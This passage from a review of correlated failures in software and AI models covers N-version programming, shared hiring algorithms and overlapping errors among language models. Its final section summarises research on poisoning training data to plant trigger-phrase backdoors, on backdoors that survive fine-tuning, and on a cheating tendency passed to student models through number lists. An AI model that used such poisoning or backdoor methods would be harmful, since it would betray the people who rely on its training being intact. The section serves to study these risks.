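Temizkan and colleagues (2017), in *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security*, extended this work to networks of computers whose products share some flaws. They searched for the arrangement of products that best resists a virus, then simulated outbreaks in which cleaned computers can catch the virus again.

The arrangement of products on a network matters as well as their number. Suppose six computers are connected in a ring, and three run one product while three run another. If the products alternate, a virus that can infect only one of them can't spread, because every neighbour runs the other product. If the three computers with each product sit side by side, four of the six links join identical neighbours, and the virus can infect half the ring. A virus that exploits a flaw in both products can infect the whole ring in either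 arrangement. A buyer who wants to spread work across several AI models therefore needs to know which models share weaknesses and which of them exchange messages.

Evidence from real firms suggests that using many software vendors can hurt a firm in a crisis. Gong, Liang and Ramasubbu (2023), in *Software-Vendor Diversification*, studied 918 large public US firms during the dot-com crash and the global financial crisis. Firms that bought software from a wider range of vendors tended to have lower stock returns and operating income. Weaknesses in firms' internal IT controls accounted for part of this link. Gong and colleagues favour the explanation that a complicated mix of software makes a firm rigid just when it needs to adapt.

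This is weak evidence against having a backup. Both crises were economic, so the study didn't test how firms cope when software fails or is attacked. A firm that buys payroll software from one vendor and accounting software from another has two vendors but no substitute for either product. Firms with many vendors may also differ in other ways. For example, some may have bought other companies and inherited both their software and their weak controls. The study is better evidence that variety is hard to manage.

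### Worse decisions with nothing broken

In all these models, a shared platform does harm only when something fails. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that sharing can make decisions worse on average even if the shared system never fails, is never attacked, and is more accurate than the alternatives.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own private method or use an algorithm available to both. The private rankings are independent, while firms that use the algorithm get identical rankings. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

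Suppose that there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Under each method, a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates that it puts in the wrong order: half as likely for the private methods, and 2.2 times less likely for the shared algorithm. The private methods put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan's formula then gives the expected value of each firm's hire:

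| A firm's expected value | Other firm uses its own method | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its own method | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 6.19, but would have got 6.21 if both had used their own methods. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

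The loss arises because the second firm repeats the first firm's mistakes. If the shared algorithm ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person, which happens 12.4% of the time. With private methods, the best candidate goes unhired only if both firms separately pass over them, which happens 11.6% of the time, even though each method is less accurate than the algorithm. The combined value would be highest, at 12.54, if one firm used the algorithm and the other its own method, but the firm using its own method would get only 6.14 and would want to switch.

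In this example the combined value falls by 0.2%, from 12.41 to 12.39, and a loss occurs only in a narrow range around the algorithm's accuracy parameter of 2.2. Below about 2.14, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own method, while above about 2.22 the algorithm is accurate enough that both firms gain from sharing it. The losses in the paper's other examples are also small. In one with two firms the loss is about 4%, and in one with three firms each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The loss can be much larger in relative terms if some candidates are worth less than their wages, because a positive total can then become negative.

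The main theorem is that for any accuracy of the private methods, some more accurate shared algorithm will produce this loss. It requires two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in each must still be better on average than the second choice. A firm that hires second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Some patterns of error violate these conditions. In one standard ranking model, sharing has no effect beyond the algorithm's accuracy. In another case, with 15 candidates, a firm does better by copying its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one.

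### Many firms, and a limit on the loss

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) studies large markets, in which many firms compete for many applicants, and also finds that a shared algorithm selects worse applicants. If each firm estimates applicants' quality independently, an applicant gets a job when the highest of their estimates is high enough. As the number of firms grows, these highest estimates come to follow the applicants' true quality, and the chance that only the best applicants get jobs approaches 100%. A single shared estimate does not improve as more firms use it.

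This depends on extreme errors being rare. If a few estimates are wildly too high, an applicant's best score reflects luck more than quality. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites a later result by Peng and Garg that independent estimates then do no better than random hiring in the limit. A shared algorithm also benefits applicants who get a job, because every firm wants the same people and so they get it at the firm they like best. Applicants who can send more applications gain less from doing so than they would if firms used separate algorithms.

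In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) studied how much value can be lost when firms choose freely, using a broader version of the hiring model with any number of firms and ranking sources. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.) The price of anarchy is the best achievable total value divided by the total value in the worst equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a set of choices that no firm would change alone. They proved that it is at most 2, so selfish choices lose at most half of the achievable value. In the three-candidate example, it is 12.54/12.39, or about 1.01.

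The proof compares the people firms hire in equilibrium with those they would hire in the best arrangement. In equilibrium, other firms have already hired some of the people a firm would hire in the best arrangement. If these people account for at least half of the best arrangement's total value, the equilibrium total is at least half of it too, since it includes them. Otherwise, more than half of the best total comes from people who are still available when a firm's turn comes. Each firm could then switch to the source it would use in the best arrangement and expect to hire someone at least as good. Because no firm wants to switch in equilibrium, the firms' hires must already be worth at least that much.

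A factor of 2 is the lowest possible limit. Kleinberg and colleagues constructed a market with two valuable candidates, one worth slightly less than the other. One ranking source always ranks the best candidate first but orders everyone else at random. The other always ranks both valuable candidates high enough that the firms will hire them. All the firms choose the first source and lose almost half of the possible value. Both sources are shared, so the loss comes from all the firms pursuing the same candidate, and it would remain even if a rival shared ranking were available to everyone.

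The limit holds only if no candidate has a negative value, which rules out the cases where Kleinberg and Raghavan found a total turning negative. Each source must also be at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. A source that is biased against some group may violate this condition. If sources can be up to twice as likely to get the order wrong as right, the limit rises from 2 to 5. With no restriction, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

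The limit allows half of all value to disappear, so it isn't very reassuring by itself, though Kleinberg and colleagues find their result reassuring. The small losses in the worked examples are more reassuring, but those markets are invented. The limit also covers only the value to firms, not what happens to applicants. It applies to harm from firms' choices, so it doesn't help a firm that has no alternative to the shared system.

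### A defence of monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan rejected most of the wider case against algorithmic monoculture. Raghavan also co-authored the 2021 result.

Hedden and Raghavan first take up systemic rejection. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. If each firm has one job and separate algorithms give each a different favourite, a person whom every firm ranks second can miss out. Under a shared algorithm, the firms have the same favourite, and once that person takes a job, the runner-up becomes the next firm's first choice. Separate algorithms may shut out different people, but Hedden and Raghavan argue that neither arrangement is generally more likely to shut out a whole social group. If every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, separate algorithms are safer. If none is, a shared algorithm can't exclude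 a whole group, though separate ones still might by chance.

The argument assumes a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if every firm hired everyone above a set score, more people would get jobs under separate algorithms, but they reply that this assumes more jobs. Their reply is convincing for jobs but less so for loans, because a bank may lend to every applicant it considers safe. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the lenders share one algorithm, 10% of good applicants can't borrow from anyone, compared with 0.001% if they use five independent algorithms.

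Another worry is that people will learn to game a single algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan think that using one algorithm could lead to either more gaming or less. One algorithm is easier to study than many, but when firms use separate algorithms, candidates may still have reason to game one firm's system instead of becoming better candidates.

They take the loss of independent information more seriously. Their main answer is that a shared system can combine several algorithms into an ensemble. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, they compared separate estimates, a single shared estimate, and a shared average of all the separate estimates. Selecting by the shared average yielded the best candidates because every decision used all the information. Separate estimates came a close second, and the single shared estimate came last.

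This result assumes independent errors, which Hedden and Raghavan themselves call implausible when they criticise the models that favour diversity. If errors overlap, both separate algorithms and an ensemble bring smaller benefits. Somebody must also pay to build the separate algorithms before anyone can average them. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to help, because a firm profits from finding good candidates whom everyone else has missed.

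The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling concerns learning over time. Suppose people choose repeatedly between two options and always pick the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone who sees its record will avoid it, so the record never recovers. If people instead fall into several groups that don't share records, some groups will probably keep trying it. In their simulations of 1,000 choices, separate groups together gathered enough evidence to identify the better option more often than one group with a shared record did. This result counts the combined evidence from all the groups, so somebody still has to collect it before anyone benefits. A shared algorithm could also try uncertain options on purpose, but a user who wants the best car today has no reason to accept one that is probably second-best for the sake of later customers.

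### Breakdowns and correlated judgement

Geer and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Temizkan and colleagues give reasons for diversity that depend on shared software failing or being attacked. If neither could happen, only the costs of diversity would remain. The hiring results and the argument about learning hold even without a breakdown, because they require only that users of one system make the same mistakes. The limit of 2 also applies only to judgement, not to the damage an outage or attack could do. Gong and colleagues' finding concerns the difficulty of managing many vendors, so it depends on neither breakdowns nor shared mistakes.

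A buyer therefore can't assume that a remedy for one problem will help with the other:

| Change | Outages and attacks | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same model on two clouds | Helps if one cloud fails | No effect |
| Use two models through one gateway | Helps unless the gateway fails | Helps if their errors differ |
| Replace separate algorithms with one shared ensemble | Creates a new single point of failure | Helps if their errors differ |
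| Repair faults faster | Helps | No effect unless someone notices the mistakes |

The 0.2% loss in the three-candidate example equals losing all the value of hiring for about 19 hours a year. Firms would certainly notice a 19-hour halt in hiring, but Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that firms might never notice a slight fall in the quality of every decision.

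## Experiments on whether different programs and models fail independently

Theorists usually have to assume a rate at which two systems fail together, and their conclusions depend heavily on that rate. Since the 1980s, researchers have also tried to measure it, first in programs written by people and more recently in AI models.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities separately write the same program, which reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986). Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. Each student's program got a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27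 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a reference program they trusted.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1% of cases. But more than one program failed on 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

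Students who had never met made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson considered was that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

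Voting still removed about 94% of failures. A single program failed on 0.07% of cases on average, and a vote of three failed on 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed in about one case in a million, rather than about 40. An engineer who assumed independence when reporting the failure rate to a regulator would therefore have understated it by a factor of about 40.

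### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA professor and leading advocate of N-version programming, objected that Knight and Leveson's results reflected only their own casual methods and their use of classroom programmers. He and his former students argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, six teams wrote the same program, each in a different language. They found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before the programs were accepted.

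*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, some joint failures came from faults in unrelated parts of the code. They found no test of independence in the UCLA team's papers. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which limited how much the programs could differ.

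They also cited a NASA experiment, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The experiment used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics took part in the analysis. Those programs didn't fail independently either, although voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

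Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument, because their critics had no failure data to show that better methods produce fewer shared faults, though the critics may have been right. Knight and Leveson had also claimed less than the critics suggested. They said that independence didn't hold for this one problem, and that nobody should use calculations that assume independence to justify trusting N-version programming in a critical system. Their programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson accepted that other programs might give different results.

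### Programs written by AI

For decades, N-version programming was used mostly in safety-critical systems because writing every program several times was expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, so people have begun to experiment with the method again. An AI model can produce five versions in minutes, but it is unclear whether they differ enough to be useful.

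Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 12 models and 224 programming-contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Each model wrote five solutions to every problem for each combination of five programming languages and three prompt styles, about 200,000 programs in total. Nogueira and colleagues discarded the 41% that failed any of three basic tests, a filter similar to Knight and Leveson's acceptance test. They ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem, including edge cases such as maximum-size inputs.

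About 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance on ordinary tests, and 72% did on edge cases. Reliability, on a scale where 1 means passing every test on every problem, rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.91 for a vote of five. This was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, which would have brought reliability to roughly 0.95.

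| Share of the possible gain that voting captured | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All from the same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Asking one model five times is therefore a poor substitute for asking different models, and telling it to be creative hardly helps. Even so, no combination of models beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, scored 0.97.

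Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them made the same basic error. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. On another problem, 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time came from just four models.

The figure of 0.44 needs careful interpretation because, when failures are rare, voting can remove nearly all of them and still fall far short of a strict target. By the same kind of calculation, the students' programs of the 1980s captured about 94% of the possible gain but failed 40 times as often as independence predicted. The baseline also treats every test of a given type as equally hard, so some of the measured overlap will come from hard tests and some from tendencies the models share. The joint failures affect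 a buyer equally in either case, but a more diverse set of models would reduce those caused by shared tendencies more than those caused by hard tests.

The 12 models were also well behind the best available in 2026. Nogueira and colleagues argue that models are most likely to fail independently on contest problems, because these have clear specifications and one correct behaviour. This is plausible for misread instructions, since a vague specification could mislead every model in the same way. It is less clear for the rest of programming, where there may be more ways to make mistakes.

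### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Most people use AI models for answers and decisions, so errors in those matter at least as much as errors in code. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), an early experiment, tested whether decision-makers who share components reject the same people. On standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for social groups. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects that depended heavily on how each user adapted the model. Two companies that build on the same model therefore won't necessarily make the same mistakes.

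A much larger later study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, Helm. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models picking at random among the three wrong options would have agreed a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

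The random baseline is too low, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one wrong option attracts 70% of errors and the other two 15% each, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong answer 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 54% of the time when both err. Much of the agreement on Helm might therefore come from well-designed trick answers. Whatever the cause, the agreement makes a second model less useful to a buyer who wants it to expose the first one's mistakes.

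Some pairs of models agreed more than others, which tempting wrong answers don't easily explain. When both models were wrong, those from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the other leaderboard. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even across companies. Kim and colleagues say that another 2025 study, by Goel and colleagues, also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, using a measure that accounted for the models' confidence. On Helm, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, so a customer who bought both as a precaution would have had almost no protection. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

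To see what this might do to job applicants, Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of candidates. When each firm picked a model at random to rank the CVs, about 20% of applicants got no interview from any of the 20 firms. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got no interview. But random ranking is an odd ideal, because competent firms should agree to reject applicants who are plainly unsuited to the job. The simulation shows that the models' rankings overlap, but not how much of that overlap is unfair.

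Many of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and their successors make far fewer mistakes on such questions. If the link between accuracy and overlap still holds, newer models will share a larger proportion of their remaining errors, but data from the older models can't confirm that.

A more recent test gives some support. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Similarity between models' answers also depended more on ability than on maker. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

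A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, about six points below the 90.5% that Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved alone. But the average model scored only about 75%, so someone with no idea which model is best would gain nearly ten points by voting. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is therefore too strong. Shared errors still lowered the vote's accuracy a lot, since 15 independent models of that average accuracy would have reached about 98%.

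### Why the all-fail rate sets a limit

For 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly. A perfect router, a program that sends each question to a model that will get it right, would therefore score 98.4%. Any system that picks one of its models' answers, including by vote, has a maximum accuracy of one minus the all-fail rate, which is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. A system that writes a new answer can exceed this limit.

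Josef Chen (2026) measured the all-fail rate for a much larger pool of models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* On a set of maths problems, the best single model was right 83.6% of the time, and all the models were wrong on 5.2% of problems. At least one model was right on the other 94.8%, so any router or vote could add at most 11.2 percentage points to the best model's score.

People who combine models usually look at the average error correlation between pairs instead. Chen proved that for three or more models this can't reveal the all-fail rate, even if every pairwise correlation is known exactly. A small example shows why. Two groups of three models each answer 100 questions:

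| Number of questions | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Each model is wrong on | 20 | 20 |
| Each pair is wrong together on | 4 | 4 |
| All three are wrong on | 4 | 0 |

Groups A and B each contain three models, and each model misses 20 of 100 questions. Any two models in a group miss four of the same questions. That is the 4% expected if they failed independently (20% of 20%), so every pairwise correlation is zero. Anyone who looked only at pairs would call the models independent and expect all three to fail on 0.8% of questions. The true rate is 4% in group A, where every pair shares the same four misses, and 0% in group B, where each pair shares a different four.

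The all-fail rate also doesn't show how well a group of models will do under a majority vote. If wrong models choose the same wrong answer, a vote fails on 4 questions in group A and 12 in group B, so group A is better for a vote even though group B has the lower all-fail rate and is better for a perfect router. Real routers may also fall short of the limit set by the all-fail rate. Chen tried four routers on a pool of 15 models, and none reliably beat the best single model. One of the routers, itself a language model, sent every question to the same model.

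### Seventeen problems that every model missed

Chen's largest test used 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were leading models when the paper appeared in June 2026. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems from the MATH-500 test, which gives the all-fail rate of 5.2%.

Chen compared this with the all-fail rate predicted from the pairwise correlations. The calculation comes from credit risk, where banks use it to estimate how many borrowers will default together. It assumes that shared difficulty varies smoothly from question to question. It predicted an all-fail rate of 2.1% using one average correlation for all the models, and 2.3% using a separate correlation for every pair. The observed rate was more than twice as high. The prediction matched the observed rate for pairs, but the gap grew as Chen added models.

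Chen's explanation is that every model fails on a small core of questions, which sets a minimum rate of joint failure, as shared causes do for backups. If this core is 3% of questions, and each model independently misses 20% of the rest, two models fail together on 6.9% of questions and ten models on 3.0%. In the smooth calculation, by contrast, adding enough models always brings the joint failure rate close to zero.

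But 17 events are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% range for the all-fail rate is 3.0% to 8.1%, and the ratio of observed to predicted failures could plausibly be from 1.7 to 3.4. An earlier version of the analysis used the wrong kind of correlation and wrongly showed a 32-fold gap. Marking errors also matter more here than in an ordinary test, because a wrong answer key makes every model appear to fail at once. Of the five Colombian questions that all 15 models missed, Manrique and colleagues judged one to be ambiguous, and another was about a document that the models hadn't received. If six of Chen's 17 problems had such defects, the all-fail rate would drop to 3.3% and most of the gap would disappear.

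Chen's other tests are smaller, but they reveal something useful about the format of the questions:

| Task | All models wrong | All-fail rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH-500) | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder maths | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| Science, written answers | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

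The last two rows use questions from the same science test, and the 79 questions in the last row had no all-fail cases when Chen asked them as multiple choice. Removing the options changed this completely. Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 52 models, the number in the multiple-choice test, all guessed blindly among four options, they would all be wrong on only about one question in three million. At least one model would nearly always guess correctly, so the all-fail rate would look excellent even if no model knew any of the answers. A doctor who asks for a diagnosis doesn't usually supply four options, so the written-answer figure is closer to what a hospital should worry about. However, a panel of five AI models marked the written answers, and those models could share errors too.

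### When one model checks another

Shared errors are especially awkward when companies use one model to check another, because the checker's agreement looks like confirmation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a simple version of this in which two checkers separately judge the same claims. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, then:

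chance that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. This formula is exact for two checkers, so the difficulty with pairwise correlations in larger groups doesn't arise.

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16 = 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one checker with a model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26, but this reduces the figure only to 8.2%, because even independent checkers would both accept 4% by chance. If the replacement also raises the average error rate, so that each checker accepts 21.3% of false claims, the figure is 8.9% and nearly half the benefit is lost. Keeping the same family but cutting both error rates to 15% would reduce the figure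 further, to 6.8%.

The measured results were close to this example. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five sets of claims, mainly using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity for signs that it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, and the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

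Using the probes instead of the models' own yes-or-no answers helped more, cutting the share from 13.3% to 9.1% at matched acceptance rates. Nearly all of this reduction came from the probes' higher accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers.

These models were modest, ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and judged fixed claims instead of another model's work. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may overlap more in real checking, but the arithmetic holds for any two checkers.

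### Choosing models for their differences

Diversity still helped in the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, where each of the 12 models gained more from voting with other models than with copies of itself. The pair whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three versions and 0.69 with five, well above the average.

Combining different models helps only when they are similarly accurate. Chen tested every group of three from 15 models and found that, on a hard test, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. When Chen used six models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. The advantage appeared in all 60 splits of the data and ranged from 1 to 5 points. On maths problems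 it was 2 points and might have been due to chance.

A buyer could also choose models for their differences before seeing their mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used file compression to compare how 38 models wrote their answers to 100 open-ended prompts. Two answers that share much of their structure can be compressed to a much smaller total size together than separately. To remove the effect of length and choice of characters, they also compressed scrambled copies of the answers and subtracted the result expected from those copies.

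Models whose writing differed more by this measure tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, after controlling for ability and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The correlation was weak, averaging −0.22, but it was negative on all ten tests. Tieman and Markou then scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models and took the 200 most diverse. Under majority vote, these groups got 11.4 of every 100 questions wrong, compared with 12.7 for groups of equal ability.

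This removes about one wrong answer in ten without better models, but the models are still far from failing independently. Of the 1.3 wrong answers avoided, about 0.8 became right answers and the rest became questions on which no three models agreed. When four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they did answer. Tieman and Markou suggest that the benefit is small partly because current models are so similar. All ten tests had fixed answers, so the method's value for agents that act over many steps is unknown.

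### What test questions cannot show

Even a large test provides little information about very rare joint failures. If the models in a group never all fail on the same question in a 300-question test, the true rate of joint failure could still be as high as 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 questions with no joint failures. Knight and Leveson equated their million cases with about 20 years of use, which is still a small sample by aviation standards. American regulators expect critical aircraft systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, or 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at that level.

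The measured rate of joint errors also depends on which problems the test designers choose. Nogueira and colleagues dropped 824 problems as too hard and 342 as too easy, because problems that almost every program fails or passes are of little use for comparing models. This was sensible for their purpose, but their figures don't describe ordinary use. A hospital whose scans are mostly clear will see fewer joint errors than a benchmark would predict, and one with an old scanner that blurs every image may see many more. Each hospital would have to measure how often models fail together on its own cases.

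Shared errors are hard to measure in real work because the correct answers aren't known. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution. They ask a model to judge both a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and two models that both do this have made the same error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. The method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it can't distinguish two models that confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one from two models that are right. Models that rarely contradict themselves will pass this check almost every time, whatever else they get wrong.

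All these experiments also assume that every model is running and that nobody is trying to make it fail. An attacker will look for the few inputs that defeat every model, and if these are easy to find, a low average overlap in failures on a benchmark gives little reassurance. It also gives little reassurance about flaws that someone has planted in a model or that it has inherited from its parent model, because these may not appear on any ordinary question.

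## Experiments on flaws that pass from one model to many

Unrelated models can fail together because a question is hard, but models can also share a flaw that came from a single source. Researchers have studied four ways such a flaw can spread, which are training data, a shared base model, habits that models have in common, and contact between agents that work together. A buyer's natural defence is to switch to a different family of models, but how well this works depends on how the flaw spreads.

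### Planted training data

Developers gather much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make larger models harder to corrupt because they train on more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, intended to teach it to write gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

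A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker who needed 0.1%, a share that earlier work had assumed, would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length.

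None of the model families that the team tried was resistant. The number of planted examples also mattered more than their percentage of the training data when the team taught Pythia, an open family of models, to switch from English to German, and when it adapted Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5. The team didn't test whether two families trained on the same planted documents would both learn the flaw. Both probably would, unless one developer had missed the documents or filtered them out. A buyer can rarely find out whether that happened, since most training data is private.

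The leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and gibberish is easy to teach. Further training on clean text also gradually weakened the language-switching flaw. The experiment shows that planting a flaw takes few documents, but it doesn't measure how often anyone has done this to a model in use.

### Flaws in a base model

An adapted model may get its flaws from its base model or from the further training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked which of the two gives a model its cognitive biases. A model with such a bias might prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two rates are equivalent. The researchers adapted two base models, OLMo and T5, on each of two sets of instructions. They trained each combination three times and measured 32 biases in each of the 12 resulting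 models.

Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same adaptation data. On a standard measure of how cleanly models fall into groups, where 1 is perfect separation, grouping by base scored 0.104, grouping by adaptation data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. Llama 2 and Mistral models showed the same pattern. Since 0.104 is still a low score, the base explains only part of a model's biases. A hospital that replaces one product with another built on the same base will probably keep much of the old pattern of bias. A product built on a different base will have a different pattern, but it will still be biased. On one test of logical reasoning, the usual adapted versions of OLMo and T5 were biased in opposite directions, which is useful to a buyer who wants one model to check another.

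Deliberately planted flaws can survive adaptation too. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a flaw planted in a base model for agents still worked more than 90% of the time after further training on thousands of clean examples. That is much less clean text than a base model sees in its original training, so the result is consistent with the gradual weakening that Souly and colleagues observed. Hostile inputs made for one model often work on others as well, and *One Leak Away* (2025) found that adapted models inherit their base model's weakness to such inputs.

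### Traits hidden in a model's output

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, and this text can carry a trait that no reader would notice. Researchers call this subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues, who told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" model that trained on the lists then named owls as its favourite animal. This worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when a Qwen student trained on text from GPT-4.1.

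Dubiński and colleagues found that a tendency to cheat can spread in the same way. Their teacher cheated in a chess environment where cheating was the only way to win. After training only on the teacher's number lists, students with the same base model cheated in 58.3% of games. The unmodified model cheated in 10.9%, and students of teachers that hadn't learned to cheat did so in at most 7.3%.

They tested transfer between model families with a harmless skill, counting letters, but not with cheating. A Qwen student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to as much as 60% after it trained on a Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family, trained on a Qwen teacher's answers, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

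The most detailed comparison is by Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small open models, so they could vary one shared property at a time. Each teacher had a favourite animal and wrote lists of numbers for its students. Tang and colleagues then counted how many students favoured that animal more than every control student did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
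|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
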